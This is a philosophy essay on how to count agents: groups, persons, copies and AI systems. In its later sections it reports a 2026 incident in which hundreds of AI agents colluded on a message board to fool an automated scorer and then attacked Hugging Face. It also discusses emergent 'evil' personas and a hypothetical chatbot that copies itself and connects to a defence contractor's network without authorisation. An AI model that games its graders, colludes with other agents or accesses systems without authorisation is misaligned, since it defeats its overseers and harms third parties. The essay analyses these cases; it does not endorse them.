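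Dan López de Sa (2007), in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice*, thinks Uzquiano's argument proves too much, because it would also imply that one person who holds two offices is two people. Suppose the committee elects the Chief Justice as its head. The Chief Justice chairs the court's session that morning, but it sounds wrong to say that the head of the committee chairs it. López de Sa suspects that whatever explains how one person can hold both offices will also explain how one set of people can be both groups.

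Hawley compares groups with Boris Johnson, who in 2015 was both Mayor of London and a Member of Parliament. He answered questions in the London Assembly as mayor, not as an MP, but he was still one man. Two boards with the same members could likewise be one object with two roles.

This is a good reply about how many objects there are, but it is less convincing about agents. Suppose the committee hears privately that a lawyer has lied, and records this as a fact. The court must go by the evidence put before it, so it continues to treat the lawyer as honest. Each body has a consistent record and acts on it, but the two records conflict. By Pettit's definition, they are two agents with different goals and representations, although the same nine people make up both. But the Chief Justice doesn't stop believing that the lawyer lied when she walks from one room to the other, even if she has to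 set the belief aside.

Rovane (2014), who allows for agents smaller than a human being, might count even more agents. If the Chief Justice kept her reasoning in each office strictly separate, Rovane could accept that there were two agents in one person. López de Sa's comparison would then support Uzquiano.

Fine explains the difference between the court and the committee by their structure. Each is a whole made of the same people, but the people are related in different ways. Structure also explains why a group acts through one member rather than another. Fine suggests that for a company to declare bankruptcy is for its chief financial officer to declare it, because of the officer's position.

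According to Pagano (2023), most philosophers who write about groups treat a group as a single thing, while a minority identify it with its many members. Uzquiano's *Groups* takes an intermediate position, that a group at any given time is nothing over and above its members as they meet a certain condition. For a queue, the condition is standing in a certain arrangement. For the committee, it would have to include the Senate's appointment and the committee's rules, so on this view too, a list of the nine members does not fully specify the committee.

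### Replacing every member

In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision on abortion, after every justice who made that decision had left the court. If "the Supreme Court" refers only to the justices of the day, no agent changed its mind, and one set of people simply disagreed with another. List and Pettit hold instead that a group agent can survive changes in its membership. There is disagreement about what has to stay the same, or at least continuous, for it to survive.

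One candidate is structure. Fine distinguishes two ways of forming a whole. A rigid embodiment consists of particular things in a particular relation. The village trust in March might be

⟨Ruth, Owen, Nadia / R⟩

where R is the relation that the deed sets up between trustees. If Tom takes Owen's seat in April, the trust becomes ⟨Ruth, Tom, Nadia / R⟩. The trust itself is a variable embodiment, which can take the form of different rigid embodiments at different times. Relations can change as well as members. Strohmaier gives the example of a reading group in which one member successfully appoints herself leader, and the group survives although R has given way to a new relation. But if both the people and their relations can change, sharing a structure can't be what makes the later group the same as the earlier one. Something else has to connect the two, such as a rule in the deed for changing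 the deed.

Fine's theory also requires a group to have some physical form whenever it exists. Brian Epstein has suggested that the Supreme Court may have existed for a time without members, perhaps when the states ratified the Constitution. If it did, it was an institution with legal powers but not yet an agent, because there was nobody to weigh evidence or decide anything.

Another candidate for what keeps an agent the same is a self-maintaining process. Living bodies replace much of their material, but on this view they remain the same individuals because their processes keep renewing one another (the operational closure that Di Paolo and Thompson describe). A firm would survive as long as its work kept supporting the people and equipment that do the work, even if its aims changed completely. Nokia began as a pulp mill in 1865 and later made rubber boots and mobile phones. The village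 trust is a harder case. If the bridge needed no repairs and the trustees didn't meet for five years, the trust would have very little activity to maintain it. But the deed and the minutes would still exist, and it would be natural to say that the same trust started work again when the handrail broke.

List and Pettit suggest identifying a group agent over time by the way its beliefs and desires evolve. This resembles Derek Parfit's account of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit calls a person at one time psychologically connected to a person at another if there are direct links between them, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that she later carries out. The connection is strong if there are at least half as many links from one day to the next as in nearly everyone's life. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, since each day you may be strongly connected to yourself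 the day before but not to yourself at age four. Because identity is transitive, Parfit also defines psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

A court has something like these links in its precedents, because each decision responds to earlier ones. So the court of 2022 could be continuous with the court of 1973 even though it rejected the earlier court's conclusion. The tidying system whose owner wiped the server overnight has no such links to its past, so on this account it is a new agent.

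Parfit also thought that some questions of identity are empty. He imagined that a club stops meeting and, years later, some former members start one with the same name and rules. He thought that unless the original rules cover this situation, there may be no fact about whether it is the same club or a new one just like it, and someone could know everything that happened without being able to say which it is. The question could still be empty even if the old club owed its landlord £200. The landlord needs to know whether the new club has to pay, and a law about debts could settle that without settling whether there was one club or two.

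### A colony that splits

When a honeybee colony swarms, the queen leaves with some of the workers, and the rest keep the comb, the honey and the developing queens, one of which will replace her. Let A be the colony before the split, B the swarm and C the colony in the old nest. B and C are different colonies, since a storm could kill one and spare the other. If A were identical to both, B and C would be identical to each other, so A can be identical to at most one of them.

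None of the three proposals picks out one successor to A. Both B and C have, or soon will have, a queen and workers who organise themselves in the usual way, and both carry on the processes that sustained A. Workers in both know where the local flowers are and respond to the same signals. A beekeeper who keeps records by hive will say that C is the old colony, while one who marks her queens with paint may say that B is. But the queen takes no part in the swarm's decisions, so her location is a poor guide to which colony is the same agent as A.

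In Parfit's version of the problem, surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into the body of one of his identical brothers. Both people who wake up believe they are Parfit, seem to remember his life and have his character. Parfit thinks that if only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived as that person. It would be strange if the success of the other transplant killed him, since it doesn't weaken the first person's connection with him. Yet he can't be identical to both. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. One person can have these relations with two successors.

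This conclusion is easier to accept for a firm than for a person. If the cleaning firm splits in two while it owes the school £600 for a hearing aid, the school doesn't need to know which successor is the original firm. Both can be liable, either for £300 each or for the full amount until somebody pays it. A person facing Parfit's operation may still want to know whether she will be the one who wakes up. If List is right that firms have no experiences, no similar worry arises for the firm.

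Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that there were two colonies all along. Hawley favours four-dimensionalism, the view that things extend through time much as roads extend through space. Two colonies could then share their early life, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. But the number of colonies in a hive in April would then depend on whether it swarmed in May. David Lewis, who defended a view of this kind about persons, replied that we can still count one road when we cross the shared stretch. This seems the right way to count agents too, because in April only one system of signals and responses directed the bees.

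### Two firms that merge

Mergers raise the same problem in reverse. Suppose the cleaning firm, which aims to be cheap, merges on equal terms with a rival that aims to be thorough. If the merged firm were identical to both, they would have been identical to each other, but they were separate firms last year, when one sued the other.

Company law can avoid this contradiction through registration. One company may absorb the other and keep its own registration, or both may close and transfer everything to a new company. But the same people could be cleaning the same floors the next morning either way, so registration is a poor guide to whether an agent has survived.

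When a firm with 5,000 staff takes over a firm with five, the larger firm clearly continues, much as a patient survives receiving a donor's kidney. When the firms are of similar size, the structural view implies that the firm whose organisation the merged firm adopts has the stronger claim to be the one that continues. On the process view, neither firm has the stronger claim, because the merger joins two self-maintaining networks into one.

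Continuity of beliefs and aims comes in degrees. Suppose we use Parfit's threshold of one half, and the merged firm keeps 80% of the cleaning firm's policies and commitments but only 30% of its rival's. By that threshold, only the cleaning firm continues. But if the two firms' policies are compatible, the merged firm could keep 60% of each firm's, and both would pass. Passing the threshold therefore can't be enough for identity, since two different firms can't both be identical to the merged one.

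A signed contract is also not enough to produce the rational unity that Rovane expects of a single agent. In the months after the merger, one office might promise schools a quick, cheap clean while another trains crews to spend three hours on every classroom. Until the managers resolve conflicts like this, the company may still be two agents trading under one name.

### Copies that choose alike

Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of Nadia and puts the two Nadias in identical sealed rooms. Each can either keep £1 or give it up, in which case the experimenter pays £10 to the other Nadia. Each wants money only for herself. They can't communicate, but they will almost certainly make the same choice, because the same reasoning takes place in both rooms.

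If r is the probability that the other Nadia makes the same choice, each Nadia can expect the following payments, in pounds:

if she gives: 10r

if she keeps: 1 + 10(1 − r)

The first amount is larger whenever r is greater than 0.55. When r is close to 1, a Nadia who gives can expect almost £10, while one who keeps can expect little more than £1. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it indicates will happen, so they recommend giving. Causal decision theorists judge an act by its effects, so they recommend keeping, which makes each Nadia £1 richer whatever the other does.

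Neither recommendation implies that the two Nadias are one agent. The dilemma arises only because they have separate interests. A single agent who cared about the total would give in both rooms, for £20 instead of £2.

The Nadias choose alike because of their common origin, not because either controls the other. If the experimenter falsely tells one Nadia that the payment is only 10p, she may change her mind, but the other will choose as before. They have no shared representation that the lie could alter, and neither can notice and compensate for the other's mistake. By Pettit's definition, this is good evidence that they are two agents.

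Treating the pattern of reasoning as the agent, which makes one decision that takes effect in both rooms, lets a trivial event change the number of agents. If a fly landed on one Nadia's hand and distracted her, one agent would become two, although nothing had changed in the other room. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, comes close to treating the pattern as the agent. It advises an agent to choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, whether in people or in copies of an AI model. But this is advice about how to choose, and two agents can both follow it.

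The case for a single agent is stronger when the copies share a goal. If both Nadias are looking for a lost child, each works out that the one nearer the river should search the bank and the other the woods. They can divide the search without talking because each knows what she would decide in the other's place. This resembles joint action in Bratman's sense, but it lacks the feedback that a single agent would have, so if one Nadia finds the child, the other goes on searching.

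If the two Nadias had radios, and each treated the other's reports as her own observations and revised the plan in response, they would start to resemble Alfie and Bettie, the couple with linked brains. But it would then hardly matter that they were copies, since two strangers who relied on each other's reports as much could search in the same way.

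## Counting agents in AI systems that run on many machines

The two Nadias are imaginary, but companies run exact copies of language models every day. A language model is a program that takes a text and predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word. A chatbot writes a reply by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Millions of people may be talking to the same chatbot at once, and it is unclear whether they are talking to one agent, millions or none.

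A chatbot that books a train for someone, notices a cancellation and books another is a good candidate for an agent by Pettit's low standard. Some philosophers would still count no agents here, because they doubt that language models have goals or representations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) add in *Where is the Mind?* that the problem of counting arises even for people who treat a chatbot's beliefs as a useful fiction, because they still have to decide which outputs belong to the same fictional believer.

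### Why the hardware does not settle the count

Suppose Priya asks a chatbot to plan a walking holiday in Wales. The chatbot runs on specialised chips, called GPUs, in data centres. One reply often needs several GPUs, and the company may send each message to a different server. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from David Chalmers, a machine in New York handles the first step, one in Texas the second and one in California the third. If Priya's conversation ran this way and each machine were a separate agent, she would have talked to three agents without noticing.

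A single machine can also process many conversations at once. The Texas machine may work on Tom's tax return while it works on Priya's holiday. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks how many minds there are when a cluster of GPUs interweaves calculations that would each produce a conscious mind if run alone. There could be many, or at most one. Shiller finds both answers coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

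The choice is easier for agents than for conscious minds. Nothing that Priya says about her bad knee affects Tom's tax return, so treating the Texas machine as one agent with two goals would not help predict what it does. Beckmann and Butlin credit Shiller with a useful distinction between a "systems-first" approach, which picks a physical system and asks whether it has the right organisation, and a "patterns-first" approach, which looks for the organisation and accepts whatever hardware carries it out. A patterns-first approach would count a phone call as one call even if it passes from mast to mast as the caller travels by train. This approach suits a functional account of agency.

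### Models, instances and threads

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. As Beckmann and Butlin report, he wants whatever we are talking to to meet five conditions:

- It processes the inputs and produces the outputs.
- It persists through the conversation.
- Its apparent beliefs and desires are coherent.
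- The beliefs and desires we attribute to it in theory are those it appears to have.
- It is a single unified system.

One candidate is the model itself, a mathematical function defined by its architecture and a set of fixed parameters. The case for counting it as the agent is that developers train one model, and many of its habits appear in every conversation. But a model is abstract, like a recipe, and could exist without anyone running it. It also doesn't change as Priya talks. Everything currently running the model, taken together, would be a concrete candidate, but its behaviour would vary too much between conversations for it to have one coherent set of aims.

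A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model over a period of time. It is concrete, and it does the processing. But it does badly on persistence, because Priya's conversation outlasts her use of any one machine, and on coherence, because each machine may be serving people with unrelated aims.

A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the processing takes place. Priya and Tom therefore have one each, even if they share a machine. This fits the way information affects behaviour, since the information about Priya's bad knee affects later suggestions only in her conversation. But a company may switch models partway through a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a slower model that reasons at greater length. That conversation would then contain two virtual instances.

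Chalmers prefers the thread, a sequence of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. Priya would then be talking to the same thing throughout, as she probably assumes. The drawback is that the agent would be spread over different models as well as different machines.

### Birch's objection

Jonathan Birch (2025) doubts that anything in these systems persists through a conversation. On Parfit's account, a person survives from day to day through links such as memories and intentions. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks that successive steps of a language model are linked only by the transcript and the abstract similarity of the parameters, and that these links are too weak to sustain a lasting mind. He calls the impression that there is such a mind the "persisting interlocutor illusion". On this view, a chatbot's reply is like a letter in which a different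 stranger writes each word after reading the words so far.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) call Birch's position illusionism. They argue instead that the characters people talk to are real patterns, which can continue even when several instances share the processing. Their view resembles Dennett's, on which a chess program's wants are real because attributing them lets us predict its moves. This is a reason to count a character as one thing, but it does not explain what connects the steps inside the machine.

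Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing those connections. They start from attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use earlier parts of a text:

1. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers.
2. In every layer, components called attention heads compute a key and a value for the token and store them. The key indicates what kind of information is there, and the value carries the information.
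3. When the model reaches a later token, each head computes a query and compares it with the stored keys.
4. The head then adds up the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query.

If vⱼ is the value stored at position j and aⱼ is its weight, the head retrieves

Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Each prediction therefore uses the results of earlier processing as well as the earlier words. Beckmann and Butlin calculate how many links this gives Llama 3 70B at its 101st token:

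8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 links

Each link carries 128 numbers, so the links carry about 8.2 million numbers in total for one prediction. The largest current models are estimated to be at least 20 times the size of this one.

The total doesn't show that the links are psychological, since a video call also carries millions of numbers. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line, and the attention links carried it forward while Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The pattern helped to cause the words that followed, as an intention would.

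Beckmann and Butlin also report a preliminary experiment on the model Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited the values it had stored for its own past replies while leaving the transcript unchanged. With the original values, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was, while with the edited values it called itself a "language model" every time. So the stored values affect what the model does next, and are not just a by-product of reading the transcript.

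Birch could still reply that the unedited values contain no information beyond what is in the transcript and the parameters, since anyone with those two can recompute them. This is true, but a state can matter even if we could work it out from something else. If a recording of a meeting and a perfect scan of Nadia's brain from before it were enough to reconstruct her memory of the meeting, that memory would still be what guides her afterwards.

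Birch's objection is also weaker against the claim that there is one agent than against the claim that there is a lasting mind. The village trust acts on its minutes, and Hutchins's navigators act on a chart. A transcript can likewise represent what Priya wants and what the chatbot has already booked. If the next step reads the transcript and acts on it, the conversation may contain one continuing agent even if Birch is right that it contains no continuing mind.

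### When the machine or the model changes

When a conversation moves to another server, that server needs the stored keys and values. Sending them is expensive, so companies usually rebuild them by running the transcript through the model again. The same model produces almost identical results. Beckmann and Butlin see two ways to describe this. Each server may host a new virtual instance that starts by reconstructing its predecessor's history, or there may be one virtual instance whose internal states occasionally need rebuilding.

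A different model can't use the old keys and values, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the new model might not plan to end with "rabbit" and might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

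This argument is less convincing for agents. Pettit requires an agent to keep pursuing its goals when the inner states that carry them change. If the new model reads in the transcript that Priya has a bad knee and two nights booked in Dolgellau, it can carry on planning the same holiday, much as a new plotter carries on from the last fix on the chart. It may lose anything the old model planned but didn't write down, such as leaving the hardest walk until her knee had rested. There is therefore a good case for counting the thread as one agent so long as its goals and main representations are in the transcript, but the case weakens as more depends on unwritten plans.

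### Personas

Tom's conversation raises a different problem if the chatbot's character changes halfway through. Developers train chatbots to behave as helpful assistants, but the underlying models can behave in other ways. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character, with broadly coherent beliefs and values, that recurs in different settings. Besides the assistant, they discuss an "evil" persona, which can emerge when researchers train a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. The model then gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They also discuss "Aura", Chalmers's name for a character that claims to be conscious, which some users believe they have brought into being.

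Some evidence suggests that personas correspond to something inside the models. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their internal activity. Accounting for 70% of the variation between roles took four dimensions in one model, eight in another and nineteen in the third. The main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like demon and ghost. As a conversation drew one model towards Aura, its activity drifted away from the assistant's end of this dimension. When the researchers limited the drift, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

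Beckmann and Butlin derive two further candidates from this work. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active, so Tom talks to two minds if Aura replaces the assistant. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces a persona, so everyone who talks to Aura on that model talks to the same mind.

On both views, minds are found where there are coherent values. This helps with prediction, since someone who expects Aura to behave like the assistant will often be wrong. But a persona might be just a personality. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his brain, and most people still think he was one person throughout. Defenders of the instance-persona view can reply that Gage kept his body, whereas we shouldn't count language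 models by their hardware. But if Aura still uses what Tom told the assistant about his tax return, then representations have carried over as well as hardware, even though the values have changed.

The model-persona view has more trouble with agency. Priya's assistant and a stranger's may run on the same mechanisms and have the same values, but what one learns doesn't affect what the other does. They are like the two Nadias in their sealed rooms, so the view seems to identify a type of agent rather than one agent.

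An example shows how much the counts can differ. Priya talks to the assistant throughout, first with model A on the New York and Texas machines, before the company switches her to model B in California. Tom talks only to model A in Texas, and his conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura. In this example, moving between machines with the same model does not start a new virtual instance.

| View | What there is one of | Count |
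|---|---|---|
| Model | A; B | 2 |
| Physical instance | New York; Texas; California | 3 |
| Virtual instance | Priya with A; Priya with B; Tom with A | 3 |
| Thread | Priya's conversation; Tom's conversation | 2 |
| Instance-persona | Priya's assistant on A; her assistant on B; Tom's assistant; Tom's Aura | 4 |
| Model-persona | The assistant on A; the assistant on B; Aura on A | 3 |

Two views can give the same number of agents but group the conversations differently. On the physical instance view, part of Priya's conversation belongs to the same agent as all of Tom's, while on the virtual instance view the two conversations belong to different agents. The thread is the most useful unit for predicting whether the chatbot will remember Priya's knee, but explaining why Tom's chatbot now claims to be conscious requires looking at the persona.

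### Seventeen copies and a crime

A court would also need to know which AI did something. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a chatbot in 2030 that offers to speed up a family's internet connection and makes seventeen copies of itself to do the work. Some of the copies consult a service that runs on another company's model, and a group of small, cheap agents surveys nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI tells the family that their home has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the AI that approved the connection.

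The original and its copies might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that the law might need. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can influence what they do.

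Thin identity may not require counting agents. If one person is answerable for everything the chatbot and its copies do, a claim against her is the same whether there was one agent or eighteen. Thick identity does require a count, because a penalty deters an agent only if it makes that agent's goals harder to achieve. Confiscating one copy's budget might not deter the other seventeen if they had different goals, but it could deter them all if they shared a goal that the money was meant to fund.

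Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI would need the A-corp's digital certificate to act on its behalf, which would make each such action traceable to the owners. They rely on incentives to produce thick identity. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail, so most of those that survived would be coherent.

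The proposal would encourage group agents to form, rather than reveal how many already exist. That may be enough for the law, which also lets people create companies by registering them. But the prediction about coherence is uncertain, because human companies can survive for years with departments working against one another. The certificate helps most with actions that require one, such as signing a contract. An AI can try a neighbour's default password without a certificate, so the unauthorised connection in the story might still be hard to trace.

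### A message board with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, many copies of AI models worked together during a security test at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of computer-security tasks, intending each to work alone. A flaw in the test made some of the tasks impossible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to one internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

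METR counts each run as an agent, which is close to the virtual instance view. Whether the group on the board was also an agent depends on whether it had its own goals and representations and acted on them.

The group had something like a goal. Agents with impossible tasks wanted a general way to make the automated scorer pass them, and hundreds worked together to find one. They also shared a mistaken picture of the scorer. They had worked out how to produce correct answers, but thought the scorer would read the record of each run and reject answers reached by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days trying to get round the imaginary check. They were acting on a representation of the scorer, as the tidying arm acted on a representation when it reached for a photograph of a cup.

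The group could also replace members and correct mistakes. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In another case, a shared file disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not answering. A teammate announced a countdown to restoring the file, then restored it when no one vetoed the plan. When the responsible agent returned, it thanked its teammate and left the file alone.

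Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. One wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning before agreeing to take such a risk. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

But each agent had a separate task and its own reasons to cooperate. METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, which might have helped with their own tasks. Only 21 showed a wish to help their peers or strengthen the collective. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, much of the attack looks like joint action, as when Ruth and Owen painted a fence together for different reasons.

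The risks agents took for one another are harder to explain by self-interest, but explaining them doesn't require a group agent either. People give blood to strangers without becoming part of the same agent. A better test would have been to tell some agents, truthfully, that they had already passed. If they had then stopped work, their own tasks were probably what mattered to them. If they had carried on, the simplest selfish explanation would have been ruled out, but they might still have been acting out of concern for their peers.

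Coordination also broke down at times. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. Others overwrote shared work or posted under the wrong name by accident. Such failures are common in human organisations too, so they are only weak evidence against the agents forming a group agent. The evidence of good coordination is also uncertain, because METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and warns that the tools may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

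Early on 12 July, many runs stopped at once, including those of all eleven agents that METR had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on, and by the next day another had become an important coordinator. This is some evidence of the robustness that Pettit requires, although it covers only a day or two.

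The agents on the board were probably well on the way to forming a group agent. They had a common project, a shared record and rules for objecting, but they followed the rules unevenly and mostly still had aims of their own. The case for counting them as one agent is stronger in the long effort to fool the scorer than in the attack. The attack grew out of that effort, and many agents joined it hoping to find something useful.

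Agreement among AI agents is much weaker evidence. Suppose each agent in a group must pick one of two arbitrary names for something, can see the others' picks and tends to follow the majority. The group may settle on one name even though neither is better and the agents have no shared goal. Like the tenants' 20.4 degrees, this would be a stable outcome that nobody was aiming for. A honeybee swarm also converges, but its scouts are looking for a good home, and a better cavity can change the result. The agents on OpenAI's message board often did different things at the same time, and that division of labour is better evidence of a common goal than unanimity would have been.

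### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board took no part in the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. METR looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. More than 90% of these 533 joined, so at most about 50 of the 500 came from this group. Many of the rest of the 500 may have finished before the attack began or had little time on the board.

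Suppose the group was itself an agent. An agent that shared useful findings on 9 July and stopped running the next day would have been part of the group at first, but not when the attack began. Similarly, a judge who retires in June is not part of the court that sits in July, even if the court still relies on her decisions. An agent that spent 11 July on another of the board's projects could have been part of the group during the attack without taking part in the attack, just as Leila's left hand is part of her while she signs a letter with her right.

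METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Its refusal alone doesn't show whether it was part of the group. If it went on accepting assignments and sharing results for the group's other projects, it was like Leila when she opposes a policy but still works for the firm. If it only read the board and left, it was more like an outsider.

Tens of thousands of other agents ran in the same set of experiments, and most never used the board. Many of these may have run on the same model as the attackers, and might well have joined if they had found it. But they contributed nothing to the board and nothing on it guided what they did, so they were not parts of any agent that formed there.

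## Whether a distributed system is one subject of experience

The agents on OpenAI's message board acted on a shared picture of the scorer, which is a reason to count them as one agent but not to think that the group felt frustrated when its plans failed. The evidence for group agents concerns what groups do with information, and it is unclear whether any amount of it could show that a group has experiences.

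### Awareness without experience

Groups clearly have awareness, in the sense of information available to use and report. List takes the distinction between awareness and experience from David Chalmers. List says that his university even goes to sleep in the holidays, when its offices close and its email accounts send automatic replies, though a sudden scandal would wake it up.

A group can also be aware of something that none of its members knows. *What it might be like to be a group agent*, by Max Kramer, gives the example of the most common age in a group whose members each know only their own. Suppose a swimming club's booking software finds that the most common age is 71 and moves the main session to the morning. The club has used this information, although no member has seen it.

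This doesn't settle whether the club has experiences, because the definition of awareness refers only to what the information does. A machine could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones without red looking like anything to it. To get from awareness to experience, we need what List calls a bridge principle, which states the physical or functional conditions that go with experience. He considers several candidates, including these:

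| Condition for experience | Could a group meet it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Being an agent | Yes | Simple robots, and perhaps thermostats, would have experiences |
| Having thoughts about one's own thoughts | Yes | Most animals would have no experiences |
| Having a living brain like a mammal's | No | It excludes aliens by definition and includes people in a coma |
| Synchronised firing of brain cells | No | Firing is also synchronised in seizures that make people lose consciousness |
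| A "global workspace" that shares information across the system | Yes | It may explain only awareness |
| Integrated information | Only to a small degree, in List's view | The theory behind it is controversial |

Intuition is not much help in choosing between these. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people were much more willing to say that a group intends something than that it feels something, but a later study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggests that the reluctance to attribute feelings to groups depends partly on culture.

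Pettit's *Consciousness Incorporated* (2018) defends a kind of group consciousness that he hopes is interesting without being mysterious. Schwitzgebel's *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) describes a mild view and a radical one to work out how much Pettit is claiming. On the mild view, "the audience was alarmed" means only that most people in the audience were alarmed. On the radical view, a group of N people can contain N + 1 streams of experience, one for each member and another for the group.

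Pettit's own example has the same pattern as the case of the three workers who had to decide on a guard against electrocution. Each worker doubted a different one of three conditions, yet their company accepted all three. Pettit compares the group to a statue, which consists of the same molecules as the clay but has a form that the molecules alone don't have. Schwitzgebel asks what makes the company's belief conscious. If it is conscious because the workers consciously accept the separate conditions, then all the experience belongs to the workers, and Pettit has added only a rule for crediting some of it to the company. If the company has an experience of thinking "all three conditions hold" that no individual has, then Pettit's view is radical after all.

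Pettit says he is setting aside the question of experience and prefers to speak of "coawareness", so his claim is probably closer to the mild view and compatible with List's.

### Block's nation

The thought experiment in which the people of China run a human body was an argument about experience from the start. *The China Brain* (Block, 1978) begins with a smaller version. Inside a hollow head, little men watch a bank of lights connected to the sense organs, and a card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man has one rule. For example, if the card reads G and light 17 comes on, he presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the rules match your functional organisation, so the body does whatever you would do.

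In the larger version, a billion people with two-way radios replace the little men for an hour, and satellites display the system's state in the sky. Functionalism, as Block understands it, implies that when someone steps on the body's foot, the whole system feels pain. He thinks this is absurd, or at least a good reason to doubt functionalism.

*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) describes Paul and Patricia Churchland's objection that an adequate simulation would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ people, a crowd so large that our intuitions about it are worthless. An eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and if each is either on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, roughly the Churchlands' number. A system with a separate person for every pattern would be impossible. But each person could imitate a brain cell instead, which would take about 100 billion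 people, more than exist but few enough for us to think about.

Another objection is that the nation would be far too slow to hold a conversation. Block replies that we might meet intelligent beings whom we could understand only through time-lapse films, and it would be odd to deny them minds for that reason.

He also considers the objection that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel pain than a crowd with radios. He answers that each of us knows from our own case that brains can have experiences, but we have no such knowledge about crowds. He adds that we can explain the system's wincing without supposing that it is in pain, because somebody designed it to imitate us.

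These are fair reasons for doubt, but Block's conclusion also requires that there be no good independent reason to accept functionalism, and Chalmers has offered one. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. Since nothing changes in how her brain works, she still says that tomatoes look bright red. If experience depended on the original cells, hers would either fade while she sincerely insisted that it hadn't, or vanish when a single cell was replaced, and both are hard to believe.

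Someone who finds Block persuasive can still accept group agents, since goals and representations may be a matter of function even if pain isn't.

### Rabbits, squid, ants and the United States

Block invented a group to embarrass functionalists. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should expect experience in a group that already exists. His argument goes roughly like this:

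1. Materialism is true, so you have experiences because of how the matter in you is organised.
2. Rabbits have experiences.
3. Aliens that evolved naturally and behaved much as we do would have experiences, however different their insides were.
4. Some such aliens could have their parts scattered through space, or consist of smaller animals, so neither feature rules out experience.
5. A scattered being need not be clever to have experiences, since rabbits aren't.
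6. The United States has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains produce experience.
7. So the United States probably has experiences of its own, in addition to those of the people in it.

Two invented species support step 4. One, the supersquid, lives in the seas of a planet around Sirius and is as intelligent as a human being. One supersquid has learned English so well that nobody could tell his side of a conversation from a person's. A supersquid's brain consists mostly of nodes in its thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light. It can send detached tentacles off to hunt, and they stay in contact on a wavelength that no other squid uses. A detached tentacle goes on taking part in all the supersquid's thinking, unlike a severed octopus arm, which no longer gets guidance from the animal's eyes. Supersquids say that they have a single stream of experience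 throughout.

The antheads are imaginary aliens from a planet around Antares that look like woolly mammoths. Their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of brain cells. They think about ten times more slowly than we do, but they are good company, find tensor calculus easy and love Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows who he was.

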